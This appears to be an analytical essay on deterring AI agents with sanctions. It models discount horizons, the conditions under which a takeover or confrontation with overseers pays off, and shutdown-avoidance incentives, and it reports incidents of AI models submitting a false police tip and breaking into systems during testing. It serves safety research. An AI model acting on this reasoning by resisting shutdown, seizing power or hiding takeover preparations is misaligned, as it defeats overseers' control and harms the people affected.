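# Matching sanction delay to an AI agent's planning horizon

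## What deterrence requires of an AI agent, and why it conflicts with limited ambition

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a loss if it is committed. Criminologists and economists developed the theory for people and firms, and lawyers and computer scientists now apply it to AI agents. These are software systems, most of them built on large language models (LLMs), that pursue a goal through many actions with little human supervision. A sanction is a loss, such as a fine or a cut in computing power, that somebody imposes on an agent because of something it did. An agent usually gains from a misdeed at once, while any sanction comes later, so a threat can change the agent's conduct only if the agent gives some weight to later events.

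Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, built a small simulated market that shows the problem. Two LLM agents each ran a firm and chose how much of two goods to produce each round. The firms could earn more by dividing the market, with each specialising in one good, than by competing. An enforcement program monitored the public record for signs of such a division. It responded first with a warning, then with fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort with a suspension, during which the firm produced nothing. In runs with any enforcement, the first step took effect around the fifth round on average. A firm that had divided the market from the start would have earned several rounds of extra profit by then.

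### Gain against expected loss

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a sufficient condition for deterring the firms:

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

Here $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit per round from collusion, $p$ is the probability that the evidence triggers enforcement, and $S$ is the loss a firm can then expect, discounted for delay. If collusion brings in an extra 100 per round and $p$ is 0.5, $S$ has to be at least 200.

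The inequality doesn't require the agent to respect the rule. It comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in the late 1960s modelled offenders as people who compare what they expect to lose from a crime with what they expect to gain. Critics have long replied that real offenders misjudge the odds or never calculate them. *'Hard AI Crime'*, by Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor, argues that this model's calculating offender resembles an AI agent more closely than a human being. Its example is a trading algorithm that learns, without anyone intending it, to place large orders and cancel them because this moves prices in its favour. The paper argues that such an agent lacks the moral capacities that blame requires, but that a legal system could still deter it. An agent is deterrable, in this sense, if it refrains from a misdeed because it expects to lose more from the sanction than it would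 gain from the misdeed.

Criminologists describe a threatened punishment by its certainty, severity and celerity. Nagin's *Deterrence* defines certainty as the probability of a sanction given a crime, severity as how harsh the sanction is, and celerity as the time between the crime and the punishment. Most modern theories concentrate on certainty and severity. Celerity is hard to measure, and its effect is ambiguous even in theory, because people are always better off postponing a fine but may reasonably want to get a prison term over with. An agent that only adds up discounted losses has no such wish, so any delay weakens any threat against it. This picture of an agent is a simplification, and perhaps a poor one for a model trained on human writing.

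### How delay shrinks a loss

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, expresses concern for the future through a discount factor, γ. This is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an outcome's weight once for every step of delay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an agent short-sighted when γ is close to zero. A loss of size $L$ that arrives $d$ steps after the misdeed weighs only $\gamma^d L$ at the moment of choice, so the agent forgoes a gain $g$ when

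$$p\,\gamma^{d} L \ge g$$

This version follows from taking the delay out of $S$ and writing it separately, but it does not appear in *Institutional AI*. The table applies it to two discount factors. The last two columns give the fine that would deter a gain of 100 if the chance of enforcement were 50%.

| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Weight left after 10 steps | Weight left after 100 steps | Fine needed at 10 steps | Fine needed at 100 steps |
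|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 574 | about 7.5 million |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 | 221 | 546 |

For the agent with γ = 0.99, a moderately heavier fine makes up for the delay. For the agent with γ = 0.9 and a delay of 100 steps, the fine would have to be 75,000 times what the agent stands to gain, and hardly any agent will have that much to take. The delay is also counted in the agent's decisions, not in days. An agent that makes one decision a minute makes 43,200 of them in thirty days, so even a hearing that a court would consider prompt may come after a delay far longer than any in the table.

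The effective horizon in the second column is a rule of thumb that *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) uses to compare discount factors. An outcome exactly that far ahead keeps a bit more than a third of its weight, and later outcomes still count. Under Lattimore and Hutter's definition, reproduced in *AIXIjs* (2017), you choose the fraction of future value you are willing to ignore, then count the steps that hold the rest. Ignoring 5% gives 29 steps at γ = 0.9 and 299 steps at γ = 0.99, about three times the rule of thumb. With a hard horizon ($H$), by contrast, everything before the cut-off counts in full and everything after it counts for nothing, so a fine that falls after the cut-off cannot deter, however large it is. A known end date has the same effect. Lin and colleagues, whose market game *Institutional AI* replicates, ran 50 rounds but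 did not tell the firms the number, so no firm could identify a final round after which fines would stop.

Samiei and colleagues also give a toy problem that resembles a sanctioned misdeed. One path pays 10 immediately. The other pays nothing, then 50, then takes the 50 back, so it is worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. Agents with γ between 0.3 and 0.7 choose the second path, while those at 0.8 and above take the 10. Agents at 0.1 and 0.2 also take the 10, but mainly because they heavily discount the gain, which is a step away. A loss equal to the gain never makes the second path's value negative for an agent with γ under 1. The patient agent declines that path because the first one pays something, so an agent with no paying legitimate alternative would need a heavier penalty to be deterred.

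### What "horizon" can mean

People use the word for at least three properties of an agent, and a threatened sanction depends on only two of them.

An agent's horizon can mean how far ahead it cares, which γ or $H$ describes, or how far ahead it can plan. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) discusses planners that consider only action sequences of a fixed length, and cites work showing that it can help to plan with one discount factor and evaluate results with another. The two horizons can therefore differ in practice. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between how much the timing of outcomes affects their value to an agent and the future moment at which those outcomes are assessed.

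The remaining sense is the length of task an agent can complete, which is the number that appears in product announcements. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) quotes Anthropic's claim from 2025 that its coding agent could work continuously for several hours, and the strongest agents of late 2026 often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Task length is a poor guide to deterrability, because an agent that works for a day might give no weight to anything after the job ends, while one that can complete only ten-minute tasks might still avoid a fine due next week.

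To deter an agent, a sanction must come soon enough that the agent both foresees it and cares about it, since an agent gives little or no weight to outcomes beyond a certain distance. The agent's planning horizon, meaning how far ahead outcomes still affect its choices, is therefore the shorter of how far it can foresee and how far it cares. Foresight is easier to extend from outside, because a notice can inform the agent of a coming penalty but can't make it care about a date to which it gives no weight. In the market experiment, each firm received a notice every round with its current status and the penalties it faced, so the model didn't have to work out what the enforcement program would do next.

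### Threats and training penalties

Developers can also penalise an AI system during training, which can change its behaviour without requiring it to foresee the penalty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues on pricing agents that used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. The experimenters added a penalty to the learning rule whenever an agent priced above the market average. Collusion dropped sharply as the penalty grew, and approached zero for large penalties. The updates lowered the agents' estimates of what high prices were worth, so the agents chose differently.

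A threatened sanction does not change the agent, so it depends on the trained agent anticipating the loss. In criminology, Nagin draws a similar distinction between general deterrence, the effect of the threat of punishment, and specific deterrence, the effect of having experienced it. He reports that imprisonment has no effect on later offending or makes it slightly worse. The parallel is loose, because a training update can come close to rewriting a model's preferences, which a prison term does not do to a prisoner.

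Matching a sanction's delay to an agent's planning horizon concerns how the agent responds to the threat of a sanction. The discount factor that developers set during training may not match how the finished agent weighs the future, so nobody can infer the agent's patience from its training settings alone. Experiments on deployed agents also seldom isolate the effect of the threat. The LLM firms, for example, kept notes from round to round, and the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs with enforcement, so firms that seemed to anticipate sanctions may partly have been reacting to their records of earlier ones.

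### What an AI agent could lose

Thompson lists fines, caps on electricity and computing power, loss of internet access, and forfeiture of a bond posted for good behaviour. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) goes further and includes deregistering agents, confiscating their assets, and modifying or destroying them. For learning agents, Idowu and colleagues add direct deductions from reward. They also describe graded exclusion, from probation among low-value partners to a permanent ban, and the removal of tools, shared memory or planning range, though reducing an agent's planning range would make it harder to deter with later threats. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that the parties dealing with an offending agent narrow its permissions in proportion to the breach and restore them after it makes amends.

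Some of these measures would reduce harm even if no agent anticipated them. For example, a suspended firm cannot collude. Criminologists call this effect incapacitation, and it should not count as evidence that threats work.

When an AI agent has an owner, the owner can be fined instead of the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points to AI systems that have no owner, and proposes making those agents sanctionable themselves. This is difficult in practice because a developer can copy a sanctioned agent, alter it slightly and redeploy it with a clean record at almost no cost, a problem Idowu and colleagues call identity persistence.

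A more basic objection is that sanctions may not matter to an AI agent. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or confinement could deter them. Developers could try to build in such concerns, but Kolt expects this to backfire. An agent that valued its own funds would have a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Kolt adds that much of the harm AI agents do comes from incompetence, which threats cannot prevent.

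*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that an agent is defined by behaving in ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs, and that a penalty can interfere with this without hurting the agent. This seems right for an agent with an unfinished task, which has a use for computing power, permissions and continued operation, whatever it feels or does not feel about them. Money matters to it when money is the goal or buys something the goal needs, as in the market experiment, where the agents acted as profit-maximising firms. Even there, the evidence is mixed. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6% in that experiment, but *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that fines generally had a minor effect in a price-setting game. If the agent completes its goal before the sanction arrives, however, the reply fails, because losing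 computing power no longer hinders the agent.

### Why the same foresight makes power worth seeking

Goals that stretch well into the future may make an agent easier to deter, because it always has something left to lose, but they can also give it reason to acquire resources and protect itself. Thompson sets out the standard argument, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that resources, self-preservation and self-improvement help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. Even a factory-cleaning system does its job more reliably if it can amass the inputs it needs. Pursuing these things usually takes effort and involves risk now, while the benefits come later. An agent therefore has no reason to pursue them if it gives no weight to the future, and may have a strong reason if it gives the future a lot of weight.

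Deterrence also depends on how powerful the agent is. In Thompson's basic model, a superintelligent system that needs zinc can buy it or steal it. The system does best if it steals and goes unpunished, worst if it steals and is sanctioned, and somewhere in between if it trades honestly. The threat works because humans can still carry it out. An agent strong enough to block enforcement no longer faces the worst outcome, and the more it would lose from a sanction, the more it gains from having that strength. Kolt's worry about shutdown is an example. The prospect of being shut down gives a forward-looking agent a reason to behave, but also a reason to stop humans from using the off-switch.

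Safety researchers would prefer an unambitious agent, one that gains nothing, by its own standards, from acquiring lasting power in the outside world. The simplest way to get one is to make it indifferent to the future, but that would also make threats useless. How severe this conflict is depends on how indifferent the agent is, since a sanction may arrive much sooner than the payoff from seizing power. Two designs try to exploit this difference in timing. One brings sanctions forward so that they still deter agents with short horizons. The other limits the agent's horizon to just past the sanction.

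## When a horizon can cover the sanction but not a takeover

Both designs need an agent that looks far enough ahead to avoid a sanction but not far enough to want lasting power. The window is the range of horizons or discount factors that produce such an agent. We can work out when it exists by applying the usual discounting formula to two delays, one for the sanction and one for the takeover. None of the works cited contains this calculation, and its numbers are illustrations, not estimates of any real system.

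### Two limits on patience

Take the sanction first. Solving the earlier condition for deterrence, $p\,\gamma^{d}L \ge g$, for the discount factor gives the least patience at which the threat works:

$$\gamma \ge \left(\frac{g}{pL}\right)^{1/d}$$

A takeover reverses the order of gain and loss. The agent pays a cost $c$ now and receives a prize worth $V$ with probability $q$, but only after the takeover delay $D$, which runs from the first costly step to the payoff. It declines if $qV\gamma^{D} \le c$, which sets a ceiling on patience:

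$$\gamma \le \left(\frac{c}{qV}\right)^{1/D}$$

If the expected loss $pL$ is smaller than the gain, no amount of patience makes the threat work. If the expected prize $qV$ is no bigger than the cost, no agent attempts a takeover and there is no ceiling to worry about. In the remaining case, where $pL > g$ and $qV > c$, the floor lies below the ceiling when

$$\frac{D}{d} > \frac{\ln(qV/c)}{\ln(pL/g)}$$

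Suppose a misdeed gains 1 and brings an expected sanction of 2 ten steps later. A takeover costs 1 and brings an expected prize of 1,000 two hundred steps later. The discount factor then has a floor of about 0.933 and a ceiling of about 0.966, or effective horizons of roughly 15 and 29 steps. The right-hand side of the inequality is 9.97, so a horizon can cover the sanction but not the takeover only if the takeover takes at least about ten times as long. If the sanction takes thirty days, the takeover must take at least about ten months.

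| Case | $d$ | $D$ | Floor on γ | Ceiling on γ | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 200 | 0.933 | 0.966 | open |
| Faster takeover | 10 | 50 | 0.933 | 0.871 | closed |
| Faster takeover, faster sanction | 2 | 50 | 0.707 | 0.871 | open |
| Faster takeover, sanction ten times heavier | 10 | 50 | 0.741 | 0.871 | open |
| Starting example, prize a thousand times larger | 10 | 200 | 0.9330 | 0.9333 | barely open |

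When the takeover delay drops to 50 steps, any agent patient enough to be deterred by the sanction is also patient enough for the takeover to be worthwhile. Cutting the sanction delay to 2 steps restores a range of horizons that cover the sanction but not the takeover. A much heavier sanction also does this, provided the agent has that much to lose.

The last row shows that the required ratio of delays depends weakly on the size of the prize. Multiplying the prize by a thousand doubles the ratio, from about 10 to about 20, because the inequality contains only the logarithm of $qV/c$. This is useful because nobody can say precisely what lasting power would be worth to an AI agent. The ratio is much more sensitive to a weak sanction, rising from 10 to 72 if the expected loss exceeds the gain by only 10%.

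### Why the shape of discounting matters

All of this assumes exponential discounting, in which an outcome loses the same fraction of its weight with every step of delay. Other discount patterns give very different windows.

With a hard horizon $H$, the sanction has to fall within the cut-off and the takeover's payoff beyond it. The condition is simply

$$d \le H < D$$

as long as the expected sanction outweighs the gain. The size of the prize drops out altogether. In the example any horizon from 10 to 199 steps will do, and when the takeover delay falls to 50 steps, the window merely shrinks to between 10 and 49.

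Hard horizons also have problems, which depend on whether the cut-off moves. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares a rolling horizon, where the agent always looks the same distance ahead, with a fixed deadline, where it stops caring after a particular date. A fixed deadline brings back the problem of a known end date. If a sanction takes ten steps to arrive, it can't deter misdeeds in the last ten steps before the deadline.

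A rolling horizon avoids that final stretch, but the agent may not carry out its own plans. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent can collect a reward at any time, and the reward grows slightly with each step of waiting. An agent that looks two steps ahead always prefers to wait one more step, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter eventually stops and collects. This matters for deterrence because a rolling-horizon agent's current plans are poor evidence of what it will do later. Such an agent might have no interest in a takeover 200 steps away, but pursue the same takeover if ordinary work brought it within reach.

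Hyperbolic discounting is the difficult case. The weight on an outcome $t$ steps away is $1/(1+kt)$, where a larger $k$ means less patience. The sanction works if $k \le (pL/g - 1)/d$, and the agent declines the takeover if $k \ge (qV/c - 1)/D$. Both can hold only if

$$\frac{D}{d} \ge \frac{qV/c - 1}{pL/g - 1}$$

With the example's stakes, the right-hand side is 999. If a sanction takes ten steps, a takeover would have to take nearly ten thousand.

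Without the logarithms, a prize a thousand times larger requires a ratio about a thousand times larger. For the original delays of 10 and 200 steps to work, the expected sanction would have to be about 51 times the gain, compared with only twice the gain under exponential discounting.

A sanction ten steps away deters every agent in the table. The exponential and hyperbolic agents give it exactly half weight, the least that will deter them.

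| Discounting | Weight after 10 steps | Weight after 200 steps | Present value of 1,000 in 200 steps | Required $D/d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard horizon, $H$ from 10 to 199 | 1 | 0 | 0 | above 1 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.933 | 0.5 | about 0.000001 | 0.001 | about 10 |
| Hyperbolic, $k$ = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 48 | 999 |

The exponential agent halves the weight it gives an outcome for every ten steps of delay, so it halves the weight twenty times for an outcome 200 steps away. The hyperbolic agent halves the weight over the first ten steps, again over the next twenty, and again over the next forty. Its concern for the future has no real cutoff, so how much it cares about the near future tells you little about how far ahead it cares.

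An agent might discount hyperbolically because it doesn't know how likely it is to survive. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin et al., 2025) describes a discount function as the chance of surviving to collect an outcome. A constant, known risk of dying at each step produces exponential discounting. If the agent doesn't know the risk, and its uncertainty follows an exponential distribution, averaging over the possible risks produces the hyperbolic curve. Distant outcomes stay valuable because the risk might be very small.

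Even the figure of 999 is too favorable to the hyperbolic agent, because it treats the prize as a lump sum. Lattimore and Hutter note that hyperbolic weights have no finite sum. A benefit that continues at a constant rate forever, as lasting power might, is therefore worth more than any finite cost, however late the benefit starts, so there is no window. They suggest raising the weights to a power $\beta$ greater than 1, which makes the sum finite. With $\beta = 2$ and the lump-sum prize, the required ratio falls to about 74, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the exponential figure of 10.

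Hyperbolic agents also reverse their preferences as events come closer. Ten steps before the opportunity, an agent with $k = 0.2$ facing the same misdeed and sanction values the gain at 0.33 and the expected loss at 0.40, so it prefers to abstain. When the opportunity arrives, it values the gain at 1 and the expected loss at 0.67, so it goes ahead. This agent might accept a binding commitment in advance, such as a bond that it forfeits for misconduct.

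The same reversal also makes takeovers more attractive from a distance. An agent with $k = 5$ is too impatient to start the 200-step takeover today. But if it could arrange today for the work to begin in ten steps, it would weigh the prize at nearly fifty times the effort. It would willingly set up a process that bound it to the plan, or hand the job to another agent. A test that checks only whether the agent would start now would miss this.

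Of these patterns, only exponential discounting weighs the future the same way at every age and gives the agent plans it will stick to. Lattimore and Hutter show that no other pattern that depends only on how far away an outcome is produces such plans. Patterns that depend on the agent's age can also produce them, but the agent's horizon may move out of the window as it gets older. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the horizon for one such pattern, power discounting, which gives the reward at step $t$ a weight of $t^{-\beta}$. With $\beta = 2$, an agent that ignores the last 5% of future value looks ahead about 19 times its age, which is 1,900 steps at step 100 and 19,000 at step 1,000.

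Moore and colleagues report that people generally discount hyperbolically, and that reinforcement learning uses exponential discounting largely because it makes the mathematics tractable. Exponential discounting gives a convenient window in which the horizon covers the sanction but not a takeover, but a language model trained on human writing won't necessarily discount that way. Finding out how such models discount in practice requires experiments.

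### Catching a takeover before it pays

The argument so far assumes that nobody interferes with the takeover itself. In practice, its early stages, such as copying credentials or acquiring unauthorised computing power, may be misdeeds that overseers can detect. A long takeover then has a second disadvantage for the agent, since each step of preparation is another chance to get caught.

Suppose overseers discover and stop the preparations with probability $z$ at each step, but impose no penalty. The prize is then worth $qV[\gamma(1-z)]^{D}$, where $q$ is the chance of success if nobody intervenes, and the ceiling on patience rises by a factor of $1/(1-z)$. Detection has the same effect as making the agent discount the takeover more heavily, without weakening the deterrent effect of ordinary sanctions.

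In the case where the window closed, with a sanction after 10 steps and a takeover after 50, a detection rate of 10% per step raises the ceiling from 0.871 to 0.968 and reopens the window. Any rate below 6.7% leaves it closed. At 13% the ceiling disappears, and a takeover is not worthwhile for the agent at any level of patience. Even 10% per step is demanding, because it amounts to stopping more than 99% of attempts over 50 steps.

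Punishing the preparations reduces the detection needed. Suppose overseers catch half of all attempts at step 10 and impose a loss $M$ on the agent. It declines the takeover if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,qV\gamma^{50} \le c + \tfrac{1}{2}M\gamma^{10}$$

With the same stakes as before, the window exists only if $M$ is at least about 59. At $M = 100$ it is narrow, running from 0.933 to 0.945. To deter agents at every level of patience, $M$ would have to be 998, about as much as the expected prize. An agent with little to lose before the takeover and much to gain from it can't face a penalty that large.

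This case weakens the idea that foresight is safe up to some point and dangerous beyond it. A more patient agent gives more weight to what it would gain from a takeover, but also to getting caught on the way. If early detection is likely enough and the penalty severe enough, extra patience does no harm. But patience also gives the agent more reason to hide its preparations, and a detection rate measured on clumsy attempts may not apply to careful ones.

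### Why lasting power might be worth having

The examples assign takeover a large prize. The best-known formal argument for doing so comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between states, collects a reward in each one and discounts later rewards by γ. A state gives an agent power, in their sense, if the agent could do well from there under many different reward functions:

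$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward an agent with reward function $R$ can expect from state $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for being in $s$ itself, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

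The main proof concerns a choice between two paths, where the right-hand path offers copies of everything on the left, plus something more. For any reward function that makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of matching states produces one that makes right better. Right therefore wins for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function, which is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most". Shutdown is a dead end, so it is usually on the side with fewer options.

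When the discount factor γ is 0, the agent takes the best immediate reward, and if every state's reward comes from the same distribution, it has no tendency to keep its options open or to close them off. For every γ between 0 and 1, the preference for keeping options open appears as long as the environment has the required symmetry, so a short horizon does not by itself remove it.

The shutdown results that require less perfect symmetry apply to extremely patient agents. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that agents maximising their long-run average reward (γ = 1) tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. In a game like Pac-Man, such an agent avoids dying under most reward functions, because surviving leaves thousands of other outcomes possible. Actions that lead to more power at γ = 1 also do so when γ is close enough to 1, but Turner leaves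 open whether they remain optimal at those values.

Turner calls it speculation that very patient agents would go on to seek nearly all available resources. The informal argument compares the outcomes someone could reach with $1,000 and two months to those someone could reach with $1,000,000 and two years. The larger set of outcomes also takes longer to reach, so it should motivate only an agent that cares about what happens in two years.

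Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that none of this shows that agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. An agent can find something useful for its goals and still refuse to act immorally to get it. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers of AI systems, who will not pick reward functions at random. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence, but argues that it predicts behaviour best when agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

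Thorstad's objection can be expressed through the takeover cost $c$, which is high for an agent that dislikes disempowering people. Increasing $c$ raises the upper limit on patience, and a high enough $c$ removes it. The theorems establish that more options are often better than fewer, but they do not establish how large $qV/c$ is for any system a company might build, and the window depends on that ratio.

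### When shutdown is itself the motive

A takeover can also be worth having simply because it removes the risk of shutdown. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, builds a model around this motive. At every step the agent earns a reward $r$ if it is still running, and humans shut it down for good with a fixed probability. Saklakov calls that probability $p$; writing it as $h$ keeps it apart from the chance of a sanction. An agent that stays under human control can expect

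$$V_{\text{stay}} = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

An agent that confronts its overseers pays a cost $c$ and forgoes one step's reward, but then runs forever without risk:

$$V_{\text{confront}} = -c + \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}$$

Confrontation pays when the second value is larger. If it costs nothing beyond the missed reward, this happens above a threshold of

$$\gamma^{*} = \frac{1-\sqrt{h}}{1-h}$$

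which simplifies to $1/(1+\sqrt{h})$. For a shutdown risk of 1% per step, the threshold is about 0.91. Saklakov also works out the most that an agent would pay to escape. At γ = 0.99 and the same 1% risk, it is 48.75 steps' worth of reward, the difference between 99 for a secure future and 50.25 for an insecure one.

The table extends these figures to lower and higher risks, using Saklakov's formulas.

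| Shutdown risk per step | Patience at which free confrontation pays | Most an agent with γ = 0.99 would pay, in steps of reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.969 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 0.909 | 48.75 |
| 10% | 0.760 | 89.8 |

A higher risk of shutdown makes confrontation worthwhile for less patient agents. A more likely sanction would normally deter misbehavior, but in this model complying does not reduce the agent's risk of shutdown. The agent can avoid shutdown only by removing the people who can order it.

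In the earlier example, an agent needs a discount factor of at least 0.933 to respect a sanction that is twice the gain and arrives ten steps later. Under the model, if the background risk of shutdown is 1% and the agent loses no reward by confronting humans, every agent that patient would rather fight. Once confrontation makes the agent lose about 0.8 of a step's reward, some agents will respect the sanction without fighting. If the loss is 10 steps' reward, this holds for discount factors from 0.933 to about 0.975.

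Saklakov assumes that confrontation succeeds immediately and with certainty. Both assumptions strongly favour the agent. It might instead have to prepare for $D$ steps, working normally and facing the usual 1% risk while it prepares. The most reward that an agent with γ = 0.99 would give up to confront then drops from about 49 steps' worth to 18 if preparation takes 50 steps, and to 0.9 if it takes 200. If confrontation is immediate but failure means shutdown, the same agent needs a better than 51% chance of success even when the attempt itself loses it no reward.

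In the model, mutual suspicion could also close a window. Saklakov argues that people who know an agent would gain from confrontation, or lose nothing by it, will try to shut it down first, and that an agent expecting this has even more reason to act. By Saklakov's formula, if worried overseers raise the shutdown risk from 1% to 10% per step, the critical discount factor falls from 0.909 to 0.760, and agents with discount factors between those values gain a reason to fight.

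Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, disputes the model's use of fixed quantities. An agent that still depends on human factories and supply chains would lose more by fighting early than late, and its risk of shutdown may fall as it becomes more self-sufficient. Potapov gives the example of an AI system that gradually builds its own industrial base in space. Patience can favour cooperation for such an agent, because a conflict could wreck a project whose benefits would arrive over decades. The argument is qualitative, and it gives limited support for relying on deterrence, since an agent that humans can no longer shut down may also be one they can no longer fine.

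The more important assumption is that shutdown does not depend on the agent's conduct. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) makes the general point that the hazards an agent faces may depend on its own policy as well as on its environment. A sanction is, by definition, a response to something the agent did. If overseers never shut down a compliant agent, then $h$ is zero for that agent, and it loses at least one step's reward through confrontation, however patient it is.

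No real enforcement system would be that accurate. For a compliant agent, $h$ is the rate at which people shut it down by mistake or for unrelated reasons, such as replacing it with a newer model. At 1% per step, the ceiling for free confrontation is 0.909, below the 0.933 needed for the sanction to work, so the example has no window. At 0.1%, the ceiling rises to 0.969 and there is a window. An enforcement system that acts faster but shuts down more compliant agents would lower both limits, and could close the window instead of widening it.

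## The case for making sanctions faster

In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued that a punishment does more good the sooner it follows the crime. He reasoned that when the interval is short, people associate the two, so thinking of the crime's profit immediately reminds them of the penalty. After a long interval, onlookers see the punishment as a terrible sight and no longer as the consequence of a crime. Beccaria expected promptness to matter most for people who act on immediate and familiar associations, and less for those used to comparing many things quickly.

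If prompt punishment works by helping offenders connect the penalty to the offence, a capable AI agent might need it less than most people do. Even for people, the benefit of promptness is doubtful. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, found that late speeding tickets slowed Czech drivers about as much as early ones. But there is also a case for speed based on discounting. An agent that discounts the future gives little weight to a distant loss, even if it understands exactly what the loss is for, and a shorter delay restores that weight.

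### Lowering the patience that a threat requires

Only the sanction delay varies in the table. As in the earlier example, the expected sanction is twice the gain, and the expected prize of a takeover is 1,000 times its cost.

| Sanction delay | Least γ at which the threat works | Effective horizon at that γ | Shortest takeover delay that leaves a window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.993 | 145 steps | 997 steps |
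| 30 steps | 0.977 | 44 steps | 299 steps |
| 10 steps | 0.933 | 15 steps | 100 steps |
| 2 steps | 0.707 | 3.4 steps | 20 steps |
| 1 step | 0.5 | 2 steps | 10 steps |

Faster sanctions also make hyperbolic agents, the difficult case for any window, easier to manage. Cutting the sanction delay from ten steps to one reduces the takeover delay that a window requires from almost ten thousand steps to about a thousand. If the loss arrives in the same step as the misdeed, the shape of discounting doesn't matter. Even an agent with a γ of 0 then refrains if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, and such an agent places no value on power it could use only later.

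Faster sanctions also suit agents that own little, because smaller fines can deter them. A fine of 200 is enough to deter the agent with γ = 0.9 if there is no delay, but a delay of 100 steps raises the required fine to about 7.5 million.

Making sanctions faster is attractive for AI because it changes the institution and doesn't require agents to plan further ahead. Enforcers can measure the delay from their own logs, whereas nobody can determine an agent's patience from its training settings. Faster sanctions also work on agents from many developers at once, because a fast sanction will deter any agent that a slow one of the same size and likelihood would.

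Faster sanctions lower the minimum patience an agent needs to be deterred, but they don't change the maximum patience it can have before a takeover becomes worth attempting. In the 200-step example, an agent with γ = 0.99 would still find the takeover worthwhile. The design therefore works only if agents are already short-sighted or developers keep them that way.

### How slow detection is now

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The company discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to an ABC News story carried by 102.5 The Bone, *Anthropic AI model made false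 tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The harm was small because the police found that their site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports.

Discovery took 72 days, or about 104,000 steps for an agent that makes one decision a minute. To give a sanction at the end of that period even half its full weight, the agent would need a γ of about 0.999993, which is an effective horizon of roughly 150,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, the weight would be less than 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. Both calculations assume that the agent keeps working throughout. An agent that finishes its job within the hour may give no weight to anything afterwards.

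The incident shows how long detection can take, but it isn't clear evidence that deterrence failed. Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A threat to punish breaches of the instructions might not have covered this act. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) nevertheless includes submitting sensitive forms among the things the company's models should not have done.

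More serious incidents also came to light only afterwards. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and found that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sanction that depended on such reviews would be unlikely as well as late, so there is a lot of room for improvement.

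### Designs that act sooner

Anthropic has since built an automated check that works during a task. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

The company introduced this for containment, but a check that blocks misdeeds also makes deterrence cheaper, because the agent doesn't keep the gain when the check catches it. If the check catches a fraction $p$ of attempts, and the end of the task costs the agent $L$, it refrains when

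$$pL \ge (1-p)g$$

At $p$ = 0.5, the loss has to match the gain. If the agent keeps its gain, the fine has to be twice that gain.

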